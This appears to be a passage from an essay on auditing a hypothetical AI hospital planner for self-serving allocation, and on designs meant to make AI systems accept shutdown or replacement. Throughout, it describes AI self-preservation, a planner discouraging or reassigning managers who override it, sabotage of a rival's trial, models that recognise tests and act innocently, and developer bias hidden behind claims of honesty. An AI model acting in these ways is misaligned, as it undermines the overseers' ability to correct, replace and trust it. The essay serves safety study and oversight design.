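Upkeep also varies by chance. Suppose the monthly share normally fluctuates around 2% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. An ordinary control chart raises an alarm when a single month is more than three standard deviations from the baseline, which here means above 2.3% or below 1.7%. A cumulative-sum test adds up smaller excesses instead. If *y* is the month's excess over the baseline, in standard deviations, the rule is

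new total = max(0, old total + *y* − *k*)

The allowance *k* stops ordinary fluctuations from building up, and the test raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit *h*. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, sets *k* at half the size of the shift the user wants to detect. Its main example uses 0.5 for *k* and 5 for *h*. The total never falls below zero, so a year of low spending by the planner cannot offset later overspending.

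If upkeep grows by 1% a month, and chance fluctuations are left out, the calculation runs as follows:

| Month | Upkeep share | Excess (*y*) | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.06% | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 2.10% | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| 7 | 2.14% | 1.44 | 2.61 |
| 8 | 2.17% | 1.66 | 3.77 |
| 9 | 2.19% | 1.87 | 5.14 |

The alarm comes in month 9. The ordinary chart would raise an alarm in month 15, and software that checks only for monthly jumps of more than 5% would never raise one.

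The difference is larger when upkeep rises slightly and then stays there. Applied to the hospital, the chapter's figures give these average waits for an alarm:

| Lasting change in the upkeep share | Ordinary chart | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 months | 465 months |
| From 2% to 2.05% | 155 months | 38 months |
| From 2% to 2.1% | 44 months | 10 months |
| From 2% to 2.3% | 2 months | 2.6 months |

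The ordinary chart detects big jumps slightly faster, so users often run both, according to the chapter. The simpler rule of alerting the board whenever the share has grown by a tenth would also catch the steady growth, but chance alone would trigger it about once every 44 months. All these figures assume that the authority knows the normal variation and that one month's fluctuation does not affect the next.

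The test can give more weight to surprising purchases. *Debate*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, describes a version that adjusts each patient's score for their expected risk. If the test looks for a doubling of the odds of death, a death adds 0.60 to the total when the patient's risk was 10%, but 0.29 when it was 50%. The authority could score the planner's purchases in the same way, so that an unusual purchase would add more than a routine repair.

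### What English hospitals found after an alarm

Since 2007, Imperial College London has applied cumulative-sum tests to deaths in English hospitals across 122 diagnoses and procedures. According to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, alerts from these tests were critical in triggering the first investigation into Stafford Hospital, which exposed severe failings in emergency care.

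An alarm only shows that something has changed. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) examined 154 alerts that the national regulator had asked hospital trusts to investigate. The trusts found care that they could improve in 106 cases, and 55 of those also involved errors in how staff had coded the records. Another 22 cases involved coding errors alone, and three resulted from an unusual mix of patients. In 17 cases the trusts found nothing to improve. The other six had no review or no stated cause.

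These results probably overstate how often an alarm points to bad care. The trusts investigated themselves, and a close look at any hospital's files may turn up something to improve. Still, the hospital authority could similarly sort its own alarms into those caused by overspending, faulty records or unusual workload.

Detection would need to be faster than it was in the English system. There, the median time from crossing the threshold to sending a letter was 15 weeks, and investigations that included a review of patients' notes took a median of one year. In that year, upkeep growing at 1% a month would rise by another 13%.

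### Sending near-ties to an independent method

A rise in upkeep may come from higher electricity prices, so it doesn't prove that the planner favours itself. A planner that has favoured itself since its first day may show no rise, because the bias is already in the baseline. The authority can deal with both problems by randomising.

One test would start with decisions where two options look almost equally good and one of them supports the planner, such as the clerk's spare hour. Someone other than the planner would have to estimate the benefits, because a planner that exaggerates the value of record-keeping could make a poor option look as good as the alternative. Once the planner has given its final answer, a random draw would decide whether the authority follows that answer or uses an independent method, such as a fixed rule that does not learn from the planner's records. The authority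 would then compare how often the decisions made each way favour the planner.

If the two shares are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of decisions needed in each group is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so an impartial planner would fail the test one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a tilt of the chosen size, at 80%. For shares of 50% and 51%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4999 / 0.0001, or about 39,000 decisions in each group. With 10,000 suitable decisions a month, the test takes about eight months.

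| Near-ties decided in the planner's favour | Decisions in each group | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 39,200 | 8 months |
| 52% | 9,800 | 2 months |
| 55% | 1,560 | 9 days |
| 60% | 385 | 2 days |

A tilt of one percentage point can still matter. If each decision moves $100, the tilt shifts $10,000 a month towards the planner, enough to raise upkeep from 2% to 2.1% of the budget.

The test could take longer in practice. If the authority assigned whole wards to one method for a month at a time, the decisions within a ward would tend to resemble each other, so each would add less information. With 100 decisions per ward each month and a correlation of only 0.01 between them, the test would take about twice as long. Because the planner is retrained monthly, the test would also measure an average over several versions of it, so a tilt that grew from 50% to 52% during the test might show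 up as 51%.

Randomising also lets the authority check whether the near-ties were in fact ties. Ordinary records are poor evidence for this because the planner influences them. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) describes the same problem in medicine. If an algorithm predicts that a patient will deteriorate, a doctor may treat her in time, and the correct warning then looks like a mistake. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) argues that people monitoring an algorithm must therefore ask what it causes, which determines whether ordinary records are enough or someone has to intervene to get the data. In the hospital, wards that the planner chose for extra clerks may differ from other wards in many ways, whereas wards chosen by lot differ from the others only by chance.

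### Asking again with the stake reversed

If the planner is built on a language model, the authority can also question a copy of it without affecting any patients. An auditor could adapt the two-role test described earlier, in which models were asked about the same upgrade from opposite sides. The auditor would show the copy each past decision about buying a server twice, first with the server going to the planner and then with an identical server going to the payroll department.

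This needs far fewer decisions than the randomised test. Suppose the change of owner alters 3% of the planner's answers, 2% in its own favour and 1% the other way. The net tilt is again one percentage point, but about 2,400 pairs of answers would be enough to detect it. Fewer are needed because a consistent planner should give the same answer twice unless its stake matters, whereas two unrelated methods disagree about many near-ties by chance. A planner that often changed its answer at random would need a much larger test.

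In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) used this kind of comparison to find biases that a single answer would not reveal. They asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that the user would give money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side helped the good cause. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million, then lowered its estimate to 36 million, just under a threshold of 40 million, while repeatedly describing its answer as honest.

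On a more practical question, Claude models showed a bias towards their developer, Anthropic. They gave a lower chance that the AI bubble would burst when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic than when the user was thinking of investing in OpenAI. They often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely admitted that it had affected the estimate. An auditor who relied on a planner's stated reasons could therefore miss a bias that would show up if they compared its answers to two versions of the same question.

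Betley and colleagues point out that a model may show no bias on this test simply because it has no preference between the outcomes tested. The test's wording can also affect the result. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's self-preservation rate fell from 77% to 68% when Migliarini and colleagues described the new system as a fine-tuned version of the old one, so an auditor should change only the stake. They also warn against training models to score well on their test, because that could hide the behaviour without removing its cause.

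Hiding the owner's name may not be enough to remove a bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) studied language models that judged medical answers, including their own, and found that concealing who wrote each answer removed only about 8% of their self-preference. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) put models' names on cyber-defence plans that those models had not necessarily written, and found that, on average, seeing its own name did not change a model's score for a plan. These results suggest that a model may favour what resembles its own work even when the name on it has no effect. A hospital planner might similarly favour spending on data, no matter who is listed as the owner in the accounts.

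### Telling honest waste from self-serving choices

A planner that often chooses its own upkeep has not necessarily drifted, because those choices may be right. Researchers who study language models as judges have the same problem in detecting bias. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) calls a model's choice of its own answer "observationally ambiguous", because that answer may be better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) notes that a strong model could always prefer its own work to a much weaker model's and be correct each time.

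*The Judge Is Not Impartial* measures a model's bias towards its own answers by comparing how it ranks them with how other judges rank the same answers. The judges ranked Qwen's answers first less than 1% of the time, but Qwen still ranked them higher than the other judges did. Similarly, a planner that rarely allocates resources to its own upkeep could still be favouring itself, if an impartial planner would do so even less often.

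The hospital authority therefore needs an independent estimate of what each purchase achieves, and similar purchases for comparison. Suppose the planner overestimates the benefit of its own servers by 20% and the benefit of payroll's servers by 18%. Most of the error is then a general optimism about computers, which is wasteful but does not favour the planner in particular. If the error for payroll's servers were only 3%, the other 17 points would need an explanation. The main candidates leave different traces:

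| Why upkeep is high | Do independent figures justify it? | Does payroll get too much as well? | Does reversing the stake change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upkeep really helps patients | Yes | No | No |
| General optimism about computers | No | Yes | No |
| Records that flatter well-staffed wards | No | No | No |
| Reasoning about its own continuation | No | No | Probably |

Auditors should also shuffle the order of the options, since some language models overspend on whichever option is listed first. The third row still counts as self-serving allocation, although nothing in the planner aims at that result. If correcting the records does not end the excess, the authority should examine how it chooses between versions of the planner and whether the planner is reasoning about its own future.

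### Watching what happens to overrides

If managers' overrides fall from 100 a month to 60, the planner may be making fewer mistakes, or the managers may be missing more of them. The authority can tell which by planting flawed plans, as described earlier, and measuring how many the managers catch. If they catch half, 100 overrides suggest about 200 real mistakes. A year later, 60 overrides would suggest 120 mistakes if managers still caught half of the planted errors, but 200 if they caught only 30%, which would mean the planner hadn't improved. This estimate assumes that planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones and that managers override only flawed plans.

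The authority should also record who overrides the planner. Suppose ten of its forty bed managers make most of the overrides, and over a year the planner moves eight managers to the wards. If six of those eight were among the ten, the odds of that by chance would be about one in 800. There could be an innocent reason, since the managers who object most may also be the most skilled and useful on a busy ward. To find out, the board could check whether the planner also moved equally skilled managers who rarely objected.

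The planner could also discourage overrides without moving anyone. It might deliver plans late, offer fewer alternatives, or give a ward fewer staff in the month after its manager objected. The authority can measure each of these and track it against a fixed baseline with a cumulative-sum test. A simple before-and-after comparison could mislead, because managers tend to object in unusual weeks and the following month would often look different anyway. Wards that had similarly unusual weeks but no override make a better comparison.

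### Drawing the incentives before deployment

All of these tests need a planner that is already making decisions. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, describe a method that can be used earlier. Designers draw a causal influence diagram, which marks the system's decision and its score and uses arrows to show what each thing affects. The score can give the system a reason to control something only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that thing, to the score.

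One example is a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, and the opinions influence later clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change the opinions. If designers instead reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original tastes, changing the user's opinions no longer affects the reward. The system still has an incentive to recommend posts the user would like.

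A simple diagram for the hospital planner looks like this:

```
         +--> care on the wards ------------------------+
         |                                              |
         +--> clerks --> records of waiting times ------+
  PLAN --+                                              +--> SCORE
         +--> managers' checking time --> overrides ----+
         |                                              |
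         +--> staff for rival's trial --> replacement --+
```

The top path is the one the authority wants. In the third path, the plan sets how much time managers have to check it, which affects how often they override it, and overrides affect the score. The objective can therefore reward the planner for influencing the managers who oversee it, although nobody included them in the objective. The bottom path exists only if the score covers the period after a possible replacement.

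The diagram does not show whether the planner would give managers more or less time to check. It has a reason to give them more if overrides usually shorten waits, and less if its forecasts imply that overrides lengthen them. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot compare the strength of different incentives, that designers must already know what affects what, and that relationships that change over time are hard to represent in the diagrams.

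The method also leaves out side effects. If the bed managers' loss of skill has no effect on the planner's score, the diagram shows no incentive to cause it, but the planner may cause it anyway. A diagram of one month's plan also leaves out the yearly choice between versions of the planner. The authority would have to draw that choice separately, with its own renewal criteria as the score.

### When the planner can recognise a test

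Language models increasingly show signs of knowing when someone is testing them. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, from the AI safety organisation MIRI, cites experiments from 2025 in which models recognised tests and acted innocently to pass them. This is a serious problem for the role-swapping test, because a payroll department that suddenly needs the planner's exact model of server looks suspicious. The randomised test is harder to recognise because it uses real decisions and the draw takes place only after the planner has answered.

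The planner may also affect the data used to audit it, because it influences how well each ward records waiting times. Records often go wrong even without such influence. In the English hospitals, half of the investigations that Cecil and colleagues examined found coding problems. The independent clerks proposed earlier would help with this too, provided they also check the accounts of what the planner spends on itself.

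### What a clean record is worth

Even honest tests catch only part of the misbehaviour, and the part they catch can shrink. In 2026 the research group EleutherAI published a mathematical model of this problem at the companies that build AI. The model divides the AI work that goes into building new AI into a cooperative part and an uncooperative part, which makes later systems harder to oversee and correct. Cooperative work accidentally produces some uncooperative work, a process EleutherAI calls leakage. Uncooperative work then reproduces itself and produces ways to evade detection, while people and cooperative AI build monitors and fix what they find. At any moment,

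observed misbehaviour = share that monitors catch × true misbehaviour

In EleutherAI's central estimate, 5% of the work is uncooperative at the start and monitors catch half of it, so people observe 2.5%. If the true share doubled to 10% and monitors caught only a quarter of it, people would still observe 2.5%. In most of the simulated futures, however, observed misbehaviour rises along with the true amount, because new methods of evasion take time to develop.

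Observed misbehaviour is still a poor way to tell safe futures from unsafe ones. EleutherAI ran the model many times with different assumptions and counted a future as good if the uncooperative share stayed below 10%, which happened in 35% of them. It then compared observed misbehaviour with today's level at the point where AI contributes as much as people to building AI. When misbehaviour was no higher than today's, 60% of the futures were good, compared with 29% when it was higher. These percentages imply that about two thirds of the good futures had more observed misbehaviour at that point than there is today. For every good future, there was also a bad one whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good one's, and EleutherAI concludes that a clean record is never proof of safety.

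Gradual change was the hardest to detect. A sudden increase in uncooperative work caused a visible bump in the observed rate because evasion had not yet caught up. A smooth rise to the same level left no obvious sign, but EleutherAI had to assume unusually weak monitoring to produce that example.

The model's predictions are much less certain than its logic. EleutherAI treats all of today's misbehaviour as the kind that reproduces itself, but acknowledges that most of it isn't. In the central estimate, the uncooperative share eventually reaches about 25%, but if only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduced itself, the share would be about 1.5%. The model also keeps the rate of leakage constant, assumes that fixes never affect cooperative work by mistake, and becomes unreliable once the uncooperative share is large. Several important numbers rest on weak evidence, including the share of misbehaviour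 that monitors catch today, which EleutherAI puts anywhere between 30% and 90%. None of the percentages apply directly to a hospital planner, because it doesn't build its own successors.

One of EleutherAI's proposals would work in a hospital, though. EleutherAI compared successive safety reports from Anthropic and found that newer audits tended to detect more misbehaviour in the same models. It therefore recommends keeping old models, the settings in which people used them and the audits, so that researchers can retest the models later. The hospital authority could store each retired version of its planner with the records it worked from. If a test developed in 2030 detected twice as much bias in the 2027 version as the authority had found at the time, the board would know that the original test had missed at least half of it.

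## Can a planner be built with no stake in its own survival?

Retesting retired planners shows the hospital authority what it missed. The authority could instead try to remove a planner's reason to favour itself before the planner makes any decisions. Some ways of doing this need only a change to the accounts, while others need new kinds of objective that researchers have tried only in small experiments.

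### Taking the budget out of the planner's remit

The simplest measure is to stop the planner from deciding anything about itself. The board would set the planner's upkeep once a year, keep the money for the rival's trial in a separate account, and have people the planner can't reassign judge the results. Google does something similar with Borg, where people set each user's quota outside the system.

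This makes spending on the planner less flexible. If new sensors would start helping patients in March but the board doesn't review upkeep until December, patients wait nine months for the benefit. The board also needs its own estimate of how much upkeep is worth buying, because if it relies on the planner's forecast, that forecast still determines the budget.

Separate accounts also fail if the planner can get the same result with resources it still controls. The rival's trial may have its own money, but it has to run on real wards with nurses from the ordinary pool, and the rival will look worse if those wards are short of staff. The causal diagrams described earlier can help the authority find such routes, because it can trace every path from the plan to the planner's replacement:

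| Indirect route | Why a separate budget doesn't block it | What would block it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the trial wards short of nurses | The nurses come from the ordinary ward budget | Fix staffing in advance on the trial wards and on similar wards used for comparison |
| Send bed managers to the wards on practice days | Their time is part of the general staff pool | Fix their practice hours in advance |
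| Organise wards so that they need more data work | The board bases next year's upkeep on this year's use | Set upkeep by a formula based on patient numbers |

Blocking a route can have little effect on the authority's score. Suppose the region has 60 wards, and the board fixes staffing on two trial wards and two comparison wards for three months. If those four wards did 10% worse as a result, the authority would lose about a sixth of a point out of the 100 it scores in a year.

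However, nobody can list every route in advance, and the planner still has a reason to protect itself. In the earlier example, halving the yearly chance of replacement was worth 30 points over ten years, and separate accounts remove only some ways of gaining those points. But they do prevent the planner from overspending on servers, whether the cause is skewed records, a careless renewal process or reasoning about its own future. They also work without anyone having to understand how the planner reasons, so they are a sensible place to start.

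### What a short-sighted planner gives up

Shortening the planner's horizon weakens the reason itself. A planner that counts only the current year gains nothing by avoiding replacement, but it also has no reason to invest. Suppose a nurse training programme would lose 3 points in its first year, while the nurses are away from the wards, and add 1 point in every later year. Set beside the earlier figures for replacement, its value to the planner is:

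| Years counted | Value of the training programme | Most that halving the chance of replacement is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | 1.0 |
| 5 | +1 | 8.6 |
| 10 | +6 | 30.2 |

In this example, any planning horizon long enough to make the planner approve the training also gives it a reason to avoid being replaced. The authority could avoid this conflict by having the board decide on training, buildings and equipment, while the planner allocates what is available in the current month. The board would then need another source of long-range forecasts, and staff with time to study them.

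For the reasons given earlier, a short horizon also fails if the authority keeps choosing versions of the planner by their results over several years.

### Checks, caps and resets

A planner that benefits from managers' approval may have an incentive to make them rely on it more. Oberman, whose model of reliance came up earlier, compares three safeguards against an adviser with this incentive.

A check made only once, at deployment, puts no useful limit on the harm an adviser can cause. Testers might certify that people follow the adviser in no more than 5% of decisions, and that no message can shift behaviour by more than the share of decisions in which people follow advice. Every message passes the second test automatically, because advice affects only the decisions in which somebody follows it. Reliance can therefore grow after deployment while every message still passes. Oberman proves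 that for any certified level of reliance below 100%, and any loss short of total, a patient enough adviser can pass the check and eventually cause a greater loss.

Another safeguard is a permanent cap on reliance, enforced from outside the conversation. The cap limits how much control a person can lose from then on, but the guarantee can be weak. For example, at a discount factor of 0.9, a 5% cap guarantees only that the loss won't exceed half of the largest possible total value.

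A cap also doesn't reverse harm already done. Oberman illustrates this with a world that has one good state and one permanent bad state. If the adviser always recommends the bad state and the person follows 5% of its advice, the chance of still being in the good state after 60 rounds is 0.95⁶⁰, or less than 5%. If a hospital authority caps its reliance on a planner after the planner has closed a specialist unit, the cap will not bring back the unit's staff.

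The third safeguard is to reset reliance at regular intervals, so that the adviser has too little time to profit from building it. In Oberman's example, a message that builds reliance loses 0.1 points of approval now and adds 0.01 points in each later round of the session. With a discount factor of 0.95, the most such a message can earn back is:

- in a 15-round session, 0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097 points
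- in a 16-round session, 0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁵) ≈ 0.102 points

The adviser therefore never cultivates reliance in 15-round sessions, but does in 16-round ones. This limit depends on numbers that an authority would find hard to measure, such as how fast each message builds reliance. If that rate were doubled, the longest safe session would be 6 rounds.

Short sessions remove the incentive but don't limit the influence of an adviser that people already trust. Hospital managers rely on the planner largely out of habit, so clearing its memory every Friday would not make them start checking its plans again on Monday. The authority would have to change what the managers do, for example by having them plan a fifth of the wards each week before they see the planner's answer. If their plans were 10% worse than the planner's, this would lose about 2 points a year.

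Caps and resets also have a more general drawback, as Oberman notes. A cap limits good advice as well as bad, and a reset throws away useful memory. Neither restores skills that people have lost through disuse. A cap also depends on the people who enforce it, who may have come to rely on the system.

### Ignoring gains made through people

The authority can also change what counts towards the planner's score. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose giving an agent credit for what its actions achieve, except for anything it achieves by changing a "delicate" part of the world. A part is delicate if designers find it hard to say what state it should be in and an agent could easily manipulate it. A person's political beliefs are one example.

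The simplest example is an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path would earn 10, but someone is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The altered agent calculates its reward as if the person would stay put no matter what the agent did. By that calculation, pushing gains it nothing, so it takes the long path.

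For the hospital planner, the delicate part could be how often managers override its plans. Suppose it can either move an hour of the managers' checking time to the wards each week or hire another nurse, and its forecasts imply that fewer overrides would mean shorter waits:

| Option | Direct gain on the wards | Gain from fewer overrides | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
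| Move checking time to the wards | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Hire a nurse | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The ordinary planner cuts the checking time, while the altered one hires the nurse. The authority could treat the date of the planner's replacement the same way. The planner would take a 10% yearly chance of replacement as given and get no credit for lowering it.

To calculate such a score, someone has to estimate what the managers would have done under a different plan. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments generally can't measure this for effects that unfold over several steps, so designers need a simulator or extra assumptions. The simplest assumption is that the delicate part stays as it is now. But an agent built this way will still take advantage of changes that have already happened. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short path. A hospital planner would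 likewise take advantage of oversight that was already weak, though it had no incentive to weaken it.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had built. It slowed the change in readers' interests without noticeably reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. Readers' interests still changed because the simulation made them more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations shifted their tastes a little.

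The method is therefore safe only when the delicate part is stable enough to withstand unintended side effects. Bed managers' skills aren't that stable, because they fade with disuse. A path-specific objective would give the planner no reason to weaken those skills or to preserve them.

### Making the planner unsure of its objective

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from a different idea, that a machine can benefit from letting people stop it if it knows it may have misunderstood what they want. In the game, a robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for a human to decide whether to allow it. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but isn't sure what that is.

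Suppose a robot has a plan that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Carrying it out at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for a human who never makes mistakes, she allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, 4 more than acting without giving her the chance to stop it.

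Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

This falls below 2 when *e* is above 40%. In general, with equal gains and losses, waiting pays only when the human's error rate is lower than the chance that the plan is bad:

| Chance that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a faultless human | Error rate above which waiting stops paying |
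|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

A planner that is right 99% of the time therefore has little reason to accept review. If a manager catches half of its bad plans, waiting for her approval lowers the planner's expected results once she also rejects more than about one good plan in 200. These figures assume that people make mistakes equally often on every decision. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, people err mostly when little is at stake, so a robot can tolerate more errors than the table suggests. But they agree that a confident robot may reasonably override someone with poor judgment. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off.

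This idea is most useful to the hospital authority when the board changes its objective. A planner that is certain only waiting times matter counts being replaced by a successor designed to improve patients' recovery as a loss of 20 points a year. If it instead treated the waiting-time target as evidence of what the board wants, the board's decision to buy that successor would be further evidence, and the planner might conclude that replacement was an improvement.

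Too much uncertainty also makes a planner less useful, because one that was uncertain about everything would submit all 1,200 of its weekly decisions for approval. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Making it more deferential than this loses more value when it has more options, and a hospital planner has a very large number of them.

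The game also assumes that the robot can learn about its objective only from the human at the switch. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, consult them and decide for itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the model to a human who communicates preferences to the robot, and finds that when the human is imperfect, uncertainty is necessary but not always sufficient to keep the robot from disabling its switch. A planner that learned from years of board decisions might also become more certain about what the board wanted, and so less willing to wait, just before the board changed its mind.

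### Compensating the planner for being replaced

Utility indifference is meant to make the planner accept replacement even when it is certain of its goal. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) lists the requirements that Nate Soares and colleagues set in 2015 for a system with a shutdown button. The system should shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue its normal goal.

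The method, which Stuart Armstrong described in 2010, adds a compensating reward. As *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) explains, a system that shuts down receives whatever reward it would have expected if it had kept running. Suppose the hospital authority replaces its planner with six years left in the scoring period. The planner expected to score 600 points in those years and forecasts 480 for its successor, so its program adds the missing 120 to the planner's total. The points are only numbers in a calculation, so the authority spends nothing. Because the planner's expected total is now 600 either way, it has no reason to give up even one point to stay in place.

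The main objection is that such a planner doesn't prepare for its own replacement. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that indifference is equivalent, in a certain sense, to behaving as if shutdown will never happen. Suppose writing handover notes would lose 1 point this year and save a successor 15 points. With a 10% chance of replacement, the notes would save 1.5 points on average, more than they lose, so the authority would want them. The indifferent planner would see no value in them, because the compensation would make up for a bad handover anyway.

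*Human Control* (2023) adds that an indifferent agent may build other agents that people can't correct. A planner might, for example, set up an automatic ordering program that keeps buying supplies after the planner has stopped. Indifference therefore guarantees control only if, among other things, people stay vigilant and can shut down everything the system has created.

Indifference is also easily upset by small incentives. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* describes a simple version in which the agent lets people shut it down if avoiding shutdown would slightly hinder its goals, but not if avoiding it would slightly help them, such as by letting the agent reuse the button's parts. The hospital planner could face the same choice every week. If moving a technician off the rival's trial would save a tenth of a point on a ward, an indifferent planner would move the technician. The trial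 could then fail even though the planner wasn't trying to sabotage it, so the authority would still need to lock in the trial's staffing in advance.

### Having no preference about when to stop

Thorstad sets out the theorem behind Elliott Thornley's proposal in *The Shutdown Problem*. Under six assumptions, an agent will try to prevent shutdown if it prefers what would happen if it kept running, and will try to cause shutdown if it prefers what would happen afterwards. It will do neither only if it values the two outcomes exactly equally, so a slight benefit to either is enough to make it interfere. Thornley's proposal is meant to work despite such small benefits.

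Thornley proposes giving the agent incomplete preferences, which differ from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two identical banknotes will take whichever comes with an extra penny, but someone who can't rank a career in law against one in music may still be unable to rank them after the law firm offers another $100. Thornley wants agents to be unable to rank different shutdown times in the same way. The agent would still prefer some outcomes to others when it stops at the same time in both, so it would have a reason to work well for as long as it runs.

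Together with some further conditions, this implies that the agent never pays to change when it stops. One of the tests that researchers have used shows how. A language model has to summarise a legal case, and can either accept its present chances of an early or late shutdown or spend time on a script that will probably keep it running for longer:

| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Chance of late shutdown | Score if late | Average score |
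|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave things alone | 65% | 3 | 35% | 9 | 5.1 |
| Write the script | 25% | 1 | 75% | 7 | 5.5 |

An agent that maximises its average score writes the script. The kind of agent Thornley describes compares the two options separately for each shutdown time, finds that the script makes its work worse in both cases, and doesn't write it. A hospital planner with these preferences would refuse to give up 3 points to halve its chance of replacement, even though the average gain would be 30 points, because it would score 3 points less for any given replacement date.

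*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland et al., 2026) describes a way to train this behaviour. An agent repeats the same task many times, and the more often it has chosen a particular running time, the less reward it gets for choosing that time again. It therefore learns to vary its running time at random, while doing the best work it can in the time chosen.

The October 2026 version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* revises its results for language models, because the order of the options had partly driven the earlier ones. It covers four models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. On a scale where 1 means a perfectly even choice between running times, the specially trained models scored between 0.65 and 0.88, while models that received ordinary training scored below 0.06. The specially trained models still chose the better piece of work almost every time. On tests like the one with the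 script, they gave something up to influence their shutdown less often than the ordinarily trained models, by 5 to 20 percentage points. The reduction was larger, at 17 to 27 points, when there was little to gain from influencing shutdown. That is encouraging for cases of slow drift, in which each step gains very little. But the models were answering written questions about what they would do, and the training reduced the behaviour without eliminating it.

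Thorstad's main objection is that the method can make agents much less useful. In one of his examples, an agent collecting coins in a simple game can press a button to extend the game from two moves to five. The trained agent presses it only about half the time, even if the longer game offers a thousand times as many coins. The loss can grow without limit, because running for longer is often the right choice. Cullen and colleagues know about this problem, so they score an agent against the best it could have done in the time it chose.

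The objection has less force for the hospital planner, because the board decides when it stops, which leaves the planner few chances to choose badly. It might decline to renew a software licence that expires at midnight, but a member of staff can renew it. The authority would still have to be careful when changing the planner's target, because the planner is indifferent to when it stops but not to what it pursues while it is running. Shutting down the old planner and starting a new one would be safer than rewriting the target of one that is still running.

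Other critics argued that an agent with incomplete preferences would make choices that are worse than another available choice in every respect. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* offers theorems to show that it need not. Thorstad also doubts that such special measures are necessary. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something horrible than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI system might similarly prefer to keep running and still stop on request, if it cares about what people want or takes the request as a sign that something is wrong. This is plausible when the system gets a clear order to stop, but a planner that gradually takes technicians away from a rival's trial never gets one.

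### Can training produce the right disposition?

Most of these proposals specify what a planner should prefer. Engineers can write that preference into the formula of a conventional optimisation program, but with a planner built on a language model, they have to train the preference and hope that it holds in situations the training didn't cover.

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which training failed in this way. Agents learned to play CoinRun, a video game, on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the coin could be anywhere, the agents still got past the obstacles, but they ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level because they had learned to head right rather than to look for coins.

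Training can also partly carry over to new kinds of choices. The language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* were trained only on choices with certain outcomes, but the training also reduced how often they gave something up to influence their shutdown when outcomes were uncertain.

A hospital planner might also learn the wrong lesson. If a supplier trained it on a thousand examples of a polite handover to a successor, it might learn only to be polite about handovers. The authority should therefore test the trained planner on a task that looks quite different from those examples, such as staffing a rival's trial when nobody has mentioned replacement.

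Pierucci and colleagues conclude that developers can't rely on training when an agent is under real pressure. They propose a system of monitoring, rules, rewards and penalties that makes following the rules the agent's best option. Penalties could deter a planner from obvious interference with a trial, but they would do less to prevent cuts too small for anyone to notice. They also work only on a system that takes future penalties into account, so they wouldn't stop a bias that comes from skewed records.

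### Self-continuation under another name

Even if these measures succeed and nothing in the planner's objective mentions its own survival, a sceptic could reply that the planner will still aim to survive, under a respectable name such as "operational integrity", "continuity of service" or "data quality". Hospitals need all three, and each can be a reason to keep the present planner.

The sceptic is right about any method that relies on what the system says about itself. In the two-role experiment described earlier, models that argued against their own replacement usually cited stability and the difficulty of switching. A planner trained not to mention its survival could still make those arguments.

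Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, addresses part of this problem by calling for systems that place no value on their own continuation, which Mao defines as preferring to keep running only to the extent that this serves their goal. This would rule out a planner that valued its own survival above its usefulness. But Mao accepts that such a system may still keep itself running if it correctly judges that it would do better than its replacement. The hospital planner in the earlier calculation already meets the definition, because its only reason to avoid replacement was patients' waiting times.

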